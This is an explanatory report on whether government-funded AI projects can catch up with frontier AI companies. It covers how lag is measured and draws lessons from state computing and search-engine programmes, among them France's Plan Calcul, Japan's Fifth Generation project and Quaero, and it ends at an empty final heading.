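# Can publicly funded AI efforts close the capability gap with frontier firms?

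## What counts as a public effort and what closing the gap means

Publicly funded AI efforts are projects, mainly paid for or directed by governments, to build artificial intelligence models or the computing capacity others use to train them. Most of the models are large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from trillions of words of text and can answer questions, write code and carry out long tasks on a computer. Switzerland, Spain, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates have such projects. The strongest models, though, come from a few private companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in the field, found that American developers built every model that led its capability index from 2023 through 2025. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the leading companies' models and the public ones. Whether a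 government can close it depends partly on what counts as a public effort and what counts as closing the gap.

### Four forms of public effort

Ministries rarely train models themselves. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments written partly by builders of the Singaporean and Swiss models, uses "government" broadly to include state-backed research bodies and private firms over which the state has enough leverage to put national objectives first.

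A state can run its own laboratory. Abu Dhabi's government funds the Technology Innovation Institute, which trains the Falcon models. The institute employs the researchers and owns the models. It trained Falcon-H1, which has 34 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips.

Universities can also pool their people. Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, in Lausanne and Zurich, built the Apertus model with the national supercomputing centre, using researchers and a machine that the country was already paying for. The largest version has 70 billion parameters.

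South Korea pays companies instead. In August 2025 its government chose five teams, led by Naver, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC and LG, to build models with domestic technology, according to The Korea Times' report *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025). A year later the teams under LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced to the final round (Yoo, *South Korea advances three teams to final stage of sovereign AI-model project*, 2026). Each team is a consortium in name, but the company that leads it keeps its own management and products, which makes that company a subsidised firm.

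The remaining form of public effort gives others computing time instead of training a model itself. The European Union's AI Factories are supercomputers, financed jointly with public and private money, that give computing time to start-ups and research institutes. The United States has a comparable scheme, the National AI Research Resource. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) lists models that came out of such grants, including CroissantLLM in French, Minerva in Italian and Poro in Finnish, and adds that Europe spread its public computing time over so many projects that none had enough for a frontier model.

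The categories of public effort overlap. Spain's ALIA model comes from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, a public institute that trained it on its own machine, MareNostrum 5, so the center is both a state laboratory and a computing centre. *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, instead grades projects on a six-level scale according to how open they are, whether they serve public goals and how much control the public has. It places ALIA at the top and the AI Factories in the middle, partly because a public supercomputer does not by itself determine what people use it for. The scale measures how public a project is, not how capable its model is, so a project with a weak model can still get a perfect score.

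"Building" a model can also mean adapting an existing one. Singapore trained the first versions of its SEA-LION models from scratch. According to Schneier on Security's *Switzerland Shows Us an Alternative to Corporate AI*, more recent versions are largely adaptations of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) from Google and Alibaba. Singapore still controls the resulting models, but most of their capability came from those companies.

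### Where the frontier is

The frontier is the most capable set of AI systems that exist at a given date, whether or not they are on sale. Including systems that are not on sale is the main difficulty in applying this definition, because companies use their models internally before they sell them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before its release, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which its *System Card* (2026) calls the company's most capable model to date. Anthropic employees had been using some version of the model since 24 February, six weeks earlier, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01. That version may not have been the finished one.

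Frontier firms may never release some of their models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe staff at both companies who doubt that their newest systems can go on sale. Companies may also hold models back for commercial reasons. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected a public release. One of them described a company that never sells its large model but sells cheaper models distilled from it, meaning trained on its outputs. A follower that matched the models on sale would then still be behind the large model.

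Outsiders cannot easily tell how far frontier firms' unreleased models are ahead of their public ones. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes "unreleased" models, which only their developer can use, from "internally deployed" ones, which staff use for privileged work even if the public has them too. It describes the abilities of unreleased models as especially hard to assess. For the same reason, Epoch AI thinks its own estimates may understate how far followers trail.

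The size of the error depends on how long each side waits to release a finished model. If a company holds back a model for six months and a university consortium publishes its own as soon as it works, comparing release dates understates the consortium's lag by six months. If both wait equally long, there is no error.

### Lag in two directions

Lag is the time between a frontier model reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching the same level. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which reached several of the same test scores, 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025. This lag could be dated to either release.

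An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, uses this pair to distinguish two kinds of lag. The backward lag is how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now. In January 2025 it was 4.3 months, and it can be measured as soon as the follower's model is out. The forward lag is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. In September 2024 it was also 4.3 months, but nobody could have known that at the time. Policymakers mostly want to know the forward lag, but published measurements mostly give the backward one.

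The two can differ a lot on the same day. Suppose a test is marked out of 100, the best private score first reached 40 in September 2029, and a public model always scores ten marks below the best private one. These figures are invented.

| Date | Frontier score | Follower score | Backward lag | Forward lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2030 | 50 | 40 | 4 months | 4 months |
| May 2030 | 60 | 50 | 4 months | 4 months |
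| September 2030 | 70 | 60 | 4 months | 6 months |
| March 2031 | 80 | 70 | 6 months | 12 months |
| March 2032 | 90 | 80 | 12 months | not yet known |

Suppose the follower scores 70 in March 2031. The frontier scored 70 in September 2030, so the backward lag is six months. The frontier now stands at 80, which the follower will reach in March 2032, so the forward lag is twelve months. A minister who sees only the backward lag will underestimate the time needed to reach the current frontier by six months.

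The score gap is ten marks in every row, but the backward lag triples, because the frontier took four months to gain ten marks in the middle of the test and a year near the top, where only the hardest questions remain. If the frontier sped up, the same ten marks would represent a shorter lag. This is why scaling01 fits an S-shaped curve to scores that have a ceiling, and why Epoch AI uses an index without one. The index estimates the difficulty of many tests and the ability of each model, and Epoch AI calculates the gap in points and the gap in months separately.

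In real cases too, the lag depends on the direction of measurement. scaling01 estimated a backward lag of about five months for Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, but expected Chinese developers to match Mythos Preview eleven months after its announcement. Lag also varies by subject, so a model can be near the leaders in coding and well behind them in mathematics.

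A steady lag in months can also mislead. One common measure of a model's ability at software work is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half its attempts. According to scaling01, that length doubles about every four months. At that rate, a follower eight months behind would always manage tasks a quarter as long as the leader's. If the leader handles 16 hours of work, the follower handles four, a difference of 12 hours. Eight months later the lag is the same, but the figures are 64 and 16, a difference of 48 hours.

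### Three readings of "close the gap"

In the most literal sense, closing the gap means matching the best model, including any that companies have not released, and continuing to match it without a lag as the frontier moves. South Korea's stated aim of global competitiveness leans toward this reading.

A more modest reading of closing the gap is that the public model stays about the same distance behind the frontier, say nine months, year after year. Sieker and colleagues want something close to this. They reject the race for first place and call for the permanent availability of at least one fully open model whose abilities approach those of the leading commercial systems. This goal is met as long as the lag doesn't grow. How much lag is tolerable depends on the job. A model from last year can probably summarise planning applications well, but someone using it to defend a hospital network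 against an attacker with this month's model would have a harder time.

On the last reading, closing the gap means knowing enough to test and steer what others build. This depends on whether a government has people who can examine a frontier system and the means to act on what they find, not on how well a public model scores. Examining a system includes elicitation, which means bringing out its full ability in a test. The policy analyst Pablo Chavez, quoted by Sieker and colleagues, describes most national programmes as seeking "enough control and knowledge of AI technology to understand and react" rather than full control.

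A country could meet one of these goals without meeting another. It could keep its own model a steady distance behind the frontier and still have no access to the systems that worry it most. It could also have excellent testers and no model of its own. Whether people who have never trained a large model can examine one well is an empirical question.

### What produces capability

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is the ingredient that governments can most easily buy. Developers often report it in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip running for an hour. Algorithms determine how much capability each chip-hour yields. Meta used about 6.4 million chip-hours to train its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, while DeepSeek used 2.8 million to train V3, a larger and stronger model, according to figures collected by Lu and colleagues. The chips differed, so the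 comparison is rough.

The quality and mixture of training data matter more than the amount, at least among these models, since Apertus, V3 and the largest Llama 3 all learned from about 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments. Post-training then turns the general base model into a useful assistant or agent, and it can take little compute. Singapore's adaptation of a 70-billion-parameter Llama, which included some further general training, took roughly 76,000 chip-hours, about an eightieth of what Meta had used for Llama 3.

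A frontier project also depends on its staff, and much of what they know is unpublished. During the 54 days in which Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, nearly eight times a day. A team that has not been through such a run has to learn to recover from failures while paying for the computing time. Lu and colleagues warn that losing one lead architect can set a frontier project back by months or even years.

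### Why governments try

Security of access has become the most pressing reason for public AI efforts. A foreign supplier can raise its prices, change the model or suspend the service, and its own government can force it to act, as happened when the US government briefly cut off foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models in June 2026. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026) describes governments "scrambling to respond". The value of a domestic substitute depends on how much worse it is than the foreign service it would replace.

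Almost all public AI efforts cite language and culture as a reason for building their own models. More than 400 million people in over 20 countries use Arabic daily, and *Sovereign AI* (2025) uses this to explain the Gulf states' Arabic-first models. Apertus covers more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German, and about 40 per cent of its training data is not in English, according to Thian's *Why public AI infrastructure matters now more than ever*. Singapore's team found no good tests of how well its models handled Lao and Khmer, so it had to write them. A model can serve Khmer speakers well while being far behind the frontier in mathematics. But the language argument weakens if the big companies' models get good at Khmer too.

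Lu and colleagues argue that a model shapes how people see history and national identity, because its answers determine which framing of a sensitive subject looks reasonable. In their view, a government that relies on someone else's model gives up some of that influence. Some people will be uneasy that governments want this influence for themselves.

Industrial policy is the clearest motive in South Korea. Ha Jung-woo, the presidential secretary for AI, told reporters in December 2025 that the national project was about "the basic strength that underpins our competitiveness", according to The Korea Times. On this view, the model is partly a by-product, and training engineers to build it justifies the spending even if nobody uses the model.

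University researchers cannot afford the machines that companies use. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes the US National AI Research Resource as largely a way to pool public computing capacity for broad access. Public supercomputers also run climate models and physics research, so language model projects have to queue with other work.

The remaining reason is oversight. Sieker and colleagues worry that when a handful of companies decide how AI works, the systems come to reflect those companies' incentives, and the public loses the ability to see what is happening and influence it. A government could respond by building its own model, which gives citizens an alternative, or by employing inspectors who understand the companies' models.

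## Case histories of state computing programmes, 1960s to 1990s

Governments had tried to catch up with leading computer firms several times before they turned to AI. From the 1960s their main target was IBM, the American company that dominated the market for mainframes, the large central computers that banks, ministries and factories depended on. France spent heavily on a rival, then merged it with an American company's subsidiary. Japan's manufacturers caught up with IBM with help from a government ministry, which later failed at a more ambitious project.

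Histories like these are good evidence of how state programmes worked. Readers can use budgets, sales figures and engineers' own accounts to trace public money into a machine and see who bought it. The histories are much weaker evidence of what would have happened without the public project, since each country went through the period only once. A handful of famous programmes also cannot show what share of comparable projects succeeded, because people remember them for being large or for going wrong.

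### France's Plan Calcul

France launched the Plan Calcul ("computing plan") in 1966, when the American company General Electric controlled Bull, the country's best-known computer maker. President Charles de Gaulle's government wanted a French-controlled manufacturer, so it combined smaller French firms into the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII). In 1967 CII had 3,200 employees and 3 per cent of the French market.

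Most of the state's money reached CII through study contracts, under which the government paid for research and development. Smaller sums went to development aid and to covering losses. The yearly figures come from Chauty (1975), *Recherche scientifique, énergie atomique et informatique*, an opinion for the French Senate on the research budget. The table shows the three kinds of aid combined.

| Year | Direct state aid (million francs) | CII sales (million francs) | Staff | Share of French market |
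|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 100 | 234 | 3,200 | 3% |
| 1970 | 179 | 358 | 4,500 | 4% |
| 1972 | 193 | 650 | 7,000 | 7.1% |
| 1974 | 310 | 1,450 | 8,500 | 12% |

The plan was working by these measures. Sales grew sixfold in seven years, before adjusting for inflation, and aid fell from 43 to 21 per cent of sales.

CII's weakness was its reliance on state buyers. By January 1975 its machines made up 34 per cent, by value, of the computers in state administrations, up from 16.5 per cent four years earlier. That was nearly three times its share of the whole French market, which included the ministries, so its share among other buyers must have been below 12 per cent. The most likely reason is official preference for the national firm. IBM still had a slightly larger share than CII in the ministries, however, and about two-fifths of CII's gain there came at the expense of the old Bull company,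 which also employed French engineers.

*Plan Calcul* (2022), a history based on the programme's archives, traces how the government drifted into an arsenal system, which officials had wanted to avoid. In such a system, the state pays for a product, directs its development and buys the result.

CII could not survive on the French state alone. The government reasoned that a computer company needed about 10 per cent of the world market to cover its costs, because customers usually rented their machines and the maker had to finance each one long before it earned the money back. CII tried to reach that scale through Unidata, an alliance it formed with Siemens and Philips in 1973. The industry minister, Michel d'Ornano, later told senators that the alliance had not been a success for any of its members. In May 1975 he announced that CII would merge with Honeywell-Bull (the American company Honeywell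 had taken over Bull). French shareholders would hold 53 per cent of the new company.

The exit costs Chauty listed total 2.34 billion francs, about $550 million at the time, which is more than the roughly 1.4 billion of direct aid in the seven earlier years for which he had figures. They consist of 125 million francs for Honeywell's shares, 765 million to keep CII's accounts in order until the merger, 250 million to finish its large X4 computers and 1.2 billion in operating subsidies. The government also expected public bodies to order 4 billion francs' worth of machines from the new company, and promised to pay 55 per cent of any shortfall.

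Chauty blamed the failure on poor selling. He wrote that a computer company's success depends on its technical abilities but above all on its commercial ones, and that senior officials had refused to see this. France was now paying for access to Honeywell-Bull's worldwide sales network. His committee had been criticising the policy for years, so he had a position to defend, but the market figures support him. CII could make computers that worked but had trouble selling them outside the government.

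### Japan's support for its mainframe makers

In the late 1950s Japan still relied on IBM and other foreign suppliers for computers (Anchordoguy, *Computers, Inc*). The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) set out to change this with import barriers, subsidies, shared research and a computer rental company. Twenty years later Japanese manufacturers were exporting machines that competed directly with IBM's, which makes Japan the strongest case of catch-up in computing.

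The barriers gave Japanese firms customers while their machines were still worse than IBM's. The tariff was still 15 per cent for most trading partners after a cut in 1964, according to the notes to *Mastering the market* (Anchordoguy, 1988). Government offices used about a quarter of the computers that Japanese firms made in the 1960s. In these respects, Japanese policy resembled French policy.

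The rental company probably mattered more. The government and seven manufacturers founded the Japan Electronic Computer Company (JECC) in August 1961, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Establishment of Japan Electronic Computer Company (JECC)* (2020), a history from Japan's Information Processing Society. A state loan fund, banks and insurers lent it money. JECC bought computers from the makers and rented them to users at a monthly fee of one forty-fourth of the sale price. At that rate, a manufacturer renting out its own machines would have waited almost four years to recover the price of each one while paying to build more, so winning customers faster would have left it shorter of cash. IBM could afford that delay, and selling to JECC spared Fujitsu and NEC from it.

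A guaranteed buyer can make a company lazy, but the Japanese arrangement had a safeguard. Tech Monitor's *Japan Leasing Buys a Stake in Econocom's Japanese Operations* describes how manufacturers sold their machines to a quasi-state finance body but had to buy them back at a pre-set price when the lease ended, so a firm was left with any computers that had aged badly. The makers also had to compete for users, whereas France had put nearly all its money into one company. Anchordoguy credits this rivalry with keeping the Japanese makers from growing sluggish.

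Under foreign pressure, Japan decided in April 1971 to open its computer market. MITI responded by grouping the six remaining manufacturers into three pairs (Fujitsu with Hitachi, NEC with Toshiba, and Mitsubishi Electric with Oki) and giving them about ¥57 billion for joint development between 1972 and 1976. The pairs announced their new machines in 1974, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Three Groups of Japanese Manufacturers*. A later consortium took the same approach to memory chips.

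Fujitsu and Hitachi used the money to build computers that could run IBM's programs. IBM had committed itself to compatibility, so its System/370 of 1970 could run software written for the earlier System/360. IBM could not change the machine's basic instructions without breaking the software its customers had built up over years. Its rivals therefore knew years in advance what their computers had to do, and could concentrate on doing it faster and more cheaply. Customers who switched could keep their old programs.

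Fujitsu also had help from Gene Amdahl, a former IBM designer. Short of money for his own company, he turned to Fujitsu to manufacture his IBM-compatible mainframe. One American insurer paid $5.5 million for the machine, about a fifth less than for the IBM equivalent, according to TIME's *Pacific Overtures*. At the time of the report, Fujitsu owned about 30 per cent of Amdahl's firm.

By 1980 Fujitsu had passed IBM in the Japanese market, according to The Shashi's company history, *The IBM-compatible line and SE selling that seized the domestic lead (1974)*. In 1990 Fujitsu announced a mainframe that it said could execute up to 600 million instructions per second, against an estimated 210 million for IBM's new machine, TIME reported in *Computers Main Event Japan vs IBM*. Instruction counts are a crude measure, but nobody would have tried to compare Fujitsu's computers with IBM's in 1960.

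Imitation had drawbacks, and Japan caught up in mainframes shortly before the business declined. In 1982 IBM and the Japanese makers had a dispute over compatible machines, and in the 1990s cheap small computers took over so much of the mainframe's work that the market shrank and prices collapsed, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Brief History*.

It is hard to tell how much of this the government caused. Anchordoguy sets out the rival explanation for Japan's growth, that high saving and investment and low wages drove it. These would have helped Fujitsu without any policy. The case for JECC is the easiest to defend because its effect can be traced. The makers had to offer rentals to compete with IBM, and they lacked the cash to do so. The joint research is harder to judge, since Fujitsu might have chosen IBM compatibility and found Amdahl anyway.

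### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 MITI stopped following IBM and tried to get ahead of it. The Fifth Generation Computer Systems project aimed to create a new kind of computer that would store knowledge, reason from it and work out what its user wanted. By then Japan was no longer far behind in mainframes, but it was behind in microprocessors, the single-chip processors that were about to take over the industry. Tick (1992), who had worked on the project as a visiting researcher, wrote in *ICOT Evaluation Report* that Japanese companies had no experience of designing microprocessors.

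*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa 1993) reports that the project cost ¥54.15 billion ($417 million) over ten years and employed around 100 young engineers. In nominal yen, that is almost as much as the three mainframe groups received between 1972 and 1976. The earlier money bought more because prices were lower, but the two sums are close enough that the difference in results needs some other explanation.

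A new institute in Tokyo, ICOT, did the work under its research director, Kazuhiro Fuchi. Its laboratory grew from about 40 researchers to about 200, including foreign visitors, by Michard's (1992) count. Most were on three-year assignments from the computer companies, and ICOT could not choose the majority of its staff. In *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, Warren, one of the foreign scientists who reviewed the results in 1992, thought this was a handicap that comparable laboratories in America and Europe did not share.

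Fuchi bet the whole project on logic programming. A logic program gives the computer facts and rules to draw conclusions from, rather than a list of steps to carry out. Given that Ann is Ben's mother, that Ben is Carla's father, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can work out that Ann is Carla's grandmother without a procedure for finding grandmothers. Each use of a rule is one logical inference. Many inferences do not depend on one another, so a machine with many processors can carry them out at the same time. Fuchi hoped that logic programming would suit both intelligent software and fast parallel hardware.

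ICOT designed its own logic language, KL1, and the companies built computers specially to run it. The early PSI machines carried out inferences one at a time, while the later PIM machines ran them in parallel. ICOT's researchers also wrote an operating system of about 133,000 lines in KL1, along with a theorem prover and programs for chip design and molecular biology. Bibel (1992) reports in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* that the parallel machines reached the target of 100 million inferences per second, and that in several cases speed rose almost in proportion to the number of processors.

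By then, ordinary computers had caught up with much of ICOT's hardware. Warren reported that the latest RISC processors, general-purpose chips with a small set of simple, fast instructions, already equalled or beat the PSI machines at running logic programs. He thought it very possible that commercial parallel computers would come close to the PIM machines too, if someone adapted ICOT's software to run on them.

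An example with invented figures shows how this can happen to a good design. Suppose a special machine is planned to be ten times as fast as the best ordinary chip available when work begins, ordinary chips double in speed every 18 months, and the machine takes five years to finish. In that time ordinary chips double in speed three and a third times and become about ten times as fast, so the special machine has no advantage when it arrives. Three years later it is a quarter as fast as the chips anyone can buy. Its designers can start again with newer components, but they have few customers to share the cost, while the makers of ordinary chips spread theirs over the whole market.

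Bibel conceded that general-purpose machines might for now be improving fast enough to cancel the benefit of specialisation, but he was convinced that dedicated machines would eventually win. Tick said more bluntly that critics could accuse ICOT of naively trying to leapfrog the RISC chips.

Other researchers also could not run ICOT's programs without its special hardware, and most of the reviewers agreed that this had reduced the project's influence, according to Shapiro (1992) in *Report*. In June 1992 MITI offered the software free to anyone who wanted it. Weak demand was another problem, and better hardware would not have solved it. Kahn, in *FGCS Assessment*, pointed out that AI had not taken off as a business anywhere, because the limit was people's ability to describe new problems in a form a computer could use.

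The press treated the end of Japan's Fifth Generation project as a defeat. A June 1992 New York Times story, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, called it a bold effort that was "fizzling to a close" without technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The story quoted Fuchi's admission that critics at home and abroad now faulted the project for failing to reach "such grand goals".

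Defenders of the project say its critics applied the wrong test. In *Japan's technology policy*, Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) argue that the government never aimed at industrial competitiveness, that it was paying for basic research to benefit the international community, and that the project succeeded on this measure. Bibel took a similar view. He wrote that an economist would have to call the project "a total failure", since its economic impact was probably close to zero. As a scientist, he asked how the world differed from one without the project, and he judged it an outstanding success. That is the right question, but he answered it from his own impressions, and nobody could check what would have happened without the project.

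ICOT organised the evaluation workshop, with Fuchi in the chair, and invited overseas scientists who had "cooperated and encouraged" the project, in the words of ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992). Shapiro, one of those invited, called the speakers the "Logic Programming Mafia" and described the event as psychological warfare against the two MITI officials in the room, whom the speakers urged to keep ICOT alive. Bibel admitted that readers might think him biased. The invited scientists' praise for logic programming should therefore be discounted. Some of them also told the workshop that investing so much in machines had been a mistake, and this criticism needs no discount because it came from friends of the project who wanted it to continue.

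That criticism also weakens the defence of the project as basic research. Building complete computers with industrial manufacturers is an expensive way to test an idea about programming. Bibel replied that nobody could have demonstrated the idea without finishing the machines. That may have been true in 1982, but by the second half of the decade ICOT could have moved to commercial hardware, and it kept to its plan. Bibel considered this constancy one of the project's virtues, while the New York Times thought it had turned from a strength into a liability.

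Both camps agree that the project trained people. Tick described engineers from rival companies working together, using electronic mail, publishing abroad and taking doctorates, all rare in Japanese industry at the time. He thought this training was the real achievement, but wondered whether it had needed a national project of that size.

Treleaven (1992), in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, argued that there was no alternative to logic in 1982, when neural networks, the technology behind today's language models, were "a good seven years away". MITI's next programme took up neural networks, and Treleaven remarked that its plan read almost like the old one with "logic" crossed out and "neural networks" written in.

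### Alvey and Strategic Computing

Western governments took the Japanese announcement more seriously than events justified. In Britain, the computer industry asked for a committee to study a joint research programme, and in April 1983 the government accepted much of the committee's advice, citing concern about overseas competition (Hansard, the record of Parliament, 1983). The resulting Alvey programme had a five-year budget of £350 million, of which the state committed £200 million and industry was to provide the rest. Keliher (1987) found this spending odd for a government that preached withdrawal from the market, and made it one of the questions of his thesis, *Policy-making in information technology*.

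Companies and universities applied together for Alvey grants in areas such as knowledge-based systems, software engineering and chip design, and the programme had no central laboratory. By June 1984 the programme had approved 47 projects, made up of 30 full collaborations and 17 academic projects that companies monitored, according to Hansard (1984). The work was "pre-competitive", meaning that partners shared research and then developed their own products.

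Alvey fell short on products. Oakley, who directed the programme from 1983 to 1987, concluded in *Look Back in Alvey* that support for research and development is not enough by itself to build a high-technology industry. His verdict carries some weight because he had reason to defend the programme. Chauty had made the same complaint about selling in 1975. Oakley credited Alvey with bringing industry and universities closer together and creating a pool of skilled technologists, and the foreign scientists who reviewed the Fifth Generation project singled out much the same benefits. By 1986 another British committee was asking for $1.5 billion to follow Alvey, with almost half of it for applications (Stansell, *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project*).

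The government started a smaller successor to the Alvey programme in July 1988. The official evaluation it had commissioned, *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology* (Guy et al., 1991), came out three years later, too late to shape that decision. Fujitsu, a Japanese company, had bought ICL, the leading British computer maker, in 1990.

The United States replied with a larger and more military programme. In 1983 the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, and it spent about $1 billion on it over the following decade. It organised the research around three demonstrations: a vehicle that could drive itself, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. These gave the scientists concrete goals, but all three needed machines that could see, plan or understand speech far better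 than any that existed. The vehicle learned to follow roads slowly in tests but never reached the battlefield. By the end of the 1980s DARPA had moved its emphasis from machine intelligence to fast parallel computers, where progress was easier to see.

American computer firms meanwhile set up a research consortium in Texas, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation. More than 20 firms supported it, and it was far larger than ICOT, the institute that ran Japan's Fifth Generation project, according to a guest editorial in ICL's technical journal (1987). The project's clearest effect abroad may have been the money that other countries spent for fear of it. Nobody seems to have lost much ground to Japan because of the project.

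### Fixed and moving targets

Japan's two programmes are the closest this history comes to a controlled comparison. The same ministry ran both, many of the same companies took part, and the nominal budgets were similar. The mainframe makers were trying to match IBM, whose machines kept getting faster. But IBM's customers kept the requirements for a compatible computer stable, so each year of work brought the Japanese makers closer. ICOT fixed its design in the early 1980s, and every year chip makers that were not competing with it raised the standard it was judged against.

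Japan's mainframe makers had customers as well as a fixed target, so comparing them with ICOT does not isolate the effect of the target. JECC put their machines into offices whose staff complained, compared products and sometimes switched supplier, while ICOT's machines went mostly to researchers. France shows that a fixed target is not sufficient. It protected one company, CII, which competed with IBM, as Fujitsu did, but had a weak sales force and did not catch up.

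Frontier AI today has something in common with both Fujitsu's situation and ICOT's. Followers know the general recipe for a language model, and customers can often replace one model with another without rewriting their software, much as they could with compatible mainframes. But the frontier is advancing much faster than chips did in the 1980s. If the length of task that leading models can complete doubles every four months, as scaling01 estimates, a public team that takes a year from design to release will find that leading models can complete tasks eight times as long as when it started. A ministry that commits to one model design or one type of specialised chip for five years is closer to ICOT's position than to Fujitsu's.

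ICOT's reviewers recommended moving its software onto standard machines that other people were paying to improve. Singapore's switch to adapting open-weight models for SEA-LION follows the same logic, since its team can start again from a better model whenever another company releases one.

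## Case histories of state-backed search engines

By the mid-2000s Google had replaced IBM as the American company that other governments wanted to rival. A search engine collects web pages with programs called crawlers, stores them in an index and ranks the matches for each query. France, Germany, Japan, China and Russia all funded search projects, and none of the projects with a published market share reached 1 per cent.

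| Project and sponsor | Dates | Public money | Stated aim | Product delivered | Highest recorded market share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quaero, France | 2005–2013 | €99 million (official) | A European answer to Google, strong in multimedia | Patents, publications and multimedia tools | No public web engine |
| Theseus, Germany | 2007–2012 | €120 million (official) | Tools to index and interpret text, images and sound | Patents and publications | No public web engine |
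| Information Grand Voyage, Japan | Three years from 2007 | ¥14–15 billion, about €90 million (official budget) | Personalised search, one step beyond Google | Trial services | No general engine |
| Jike, People's Daily, China | 2010–2014 | 2 billion yuan, about $320 million (one anonymous press source) | A Chinese engine modelled on Google | Public search site | Under 0.4%, together with Panguso |
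| Panguso, Xinhua news agency, China | 2011–2014 | Not published | A state news agency's own engine | Public search site | Under 0.4%, together with Jike |
| ChinaSo, Chinese state media | From 2014 | Not published | "Authoritative National Search" | Public search site and app | Not recorded |
| Sputnik, Rostelecom, Russia | 2014–2020 | Under $42 million (official); about $20 million at first (press) | Default engine for state bodies | Public search site | Under 1% |

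"Official" here means the figure comes from a government, the European Commission or the state company that ran the project. The figure for Jike is much less reliable because it comes from an unnamed insider quoted by a Chinese technology blog. According to Quartz, the authorities told the blog to take the post down, but they might have done that whether or not the figure was right.

### Quaero and Theseus

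The French president, Jacques Chirac, and the German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, announced Quaero (Latin for "I seek") in April 2005. Chirac presented it as Europe's answer to Google and Yahoo. The partners never agreed on what to build. The French side wanted a multimedia engine that would let users find images similar to one they submitted, or search recordings through automatic transcripts. German engineers preferred a text search engine, and some disliked the project's anti-Google tone.

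A text search engine would have had the larger audience, since most people searched for text, but it would have competed with Google where Google was strongest. Multimedia search had less competition, but it depended on software that could recognise what was in a picture. That software improved sharply only once researchers began training large neural networks for the task in 2012, the year before Quaero ended.

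Germany left the Franco-German Quaero project in December 2006. DW's *Taking on Google* (2006) reported that, according to the German economics ministry, the country's new programme, Theseus, would support research instead of building a search engine. But when the European Commission approved the German aid in 2007, CORDIS's *EU clears state aid for German multimedia search engine project* described Theseus as an attempt to build the world's most advanced multimedia search engine. Theseus therefore covered images and sound as well as text, although it had supposedly begun because the Germans wanted text search. Wolfgang Sander-Beuermann, who ran a search-engine laboratory in Hanover, suspected that quarrels between the companies had contributed to the split, which seems at least as likely an explanation as the preference for text search.

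Quaero also lost nearly two years waiting for approval of its subsidy. A French innovation agency selected the project in April 2006, but the European Commission, which must approve large subsidies in case they distort competition, did not approve the aid until March 2008, nearly three years after the project was announced. The Commission found that private investors would not have backed the programme because its partners had divergent interests and its chances of success were uncertain. This finding supported the legal case for aid, but it also described real weaknesses in the project. In the meantime, Google had bought YouTube, the leading video site, so Quaero faced a strong rival in multimedia before its funding arrived.

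By then the plan had also changed from the European Google the public had heard about. The European Commission's decision (2008) describes a research programme for the automatic processing of multimedia content, run by 23 partners under the electronics group Thomson. France paid half of the five-year budget of €199 million. Thomson was building better tools for its existing customers, and expected to sell the results mainly to network operators, content distributors and film studios, according to Advanced Television's *EC OK's Thomson's Quaero* (2008).

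Quaero and Theseus together cost around €400 million and produced patents and publications but no marketable web index, according to heise's *Search engine initiative aims to build EU search*. The approved aid adds up to only €219 million. The larger figure probably includes the companies' own spending, since Quaero's full planned budget was twice its subsidy and German firms may also have matched their grants.

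Neither programme tested whether Europe could compete with Google, because neither released a search engine to the public. Defenders can still say, as with Japan's Fifth Generation project, that the research was worthwhile. The Commission approved the money on that basis, and patents and publications are what a research programme should produce.

### Japan's Information Grand Voyage

The Information Grand Voyage was a project of Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), the successor to the ministry that had backed the mainframe makers and the Fifth Generation project. The Irish Times' *For the chop* reported that Google was only the fifth most popular search engine in Japan at the time, far behind Yahoo!. METI was trying to act before Google took over. METI official Toshihide Yahiro gave the example of a woman who sees a handbag in an internet television drama, uses her remote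 control to find out who sells it, and follows her phone's directions to the shop.

METI put Hitachi Consulting in charge and divided the work among ten partnerships, each with its own search function. NTT Data, for example, worked with two Toyota companies on interactive car navigation. An even split of the budget would have given each partnership about €9 million. The products were sensible for firms good at phones and cars, and some resemble services that people now use every day. But Google put every kind of question through one search box, while a navigation system and a handbag finder have different users and collect different data, so success in one partnership would have done little for the other nine.

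### Jike, ChinaSo and Sputnik

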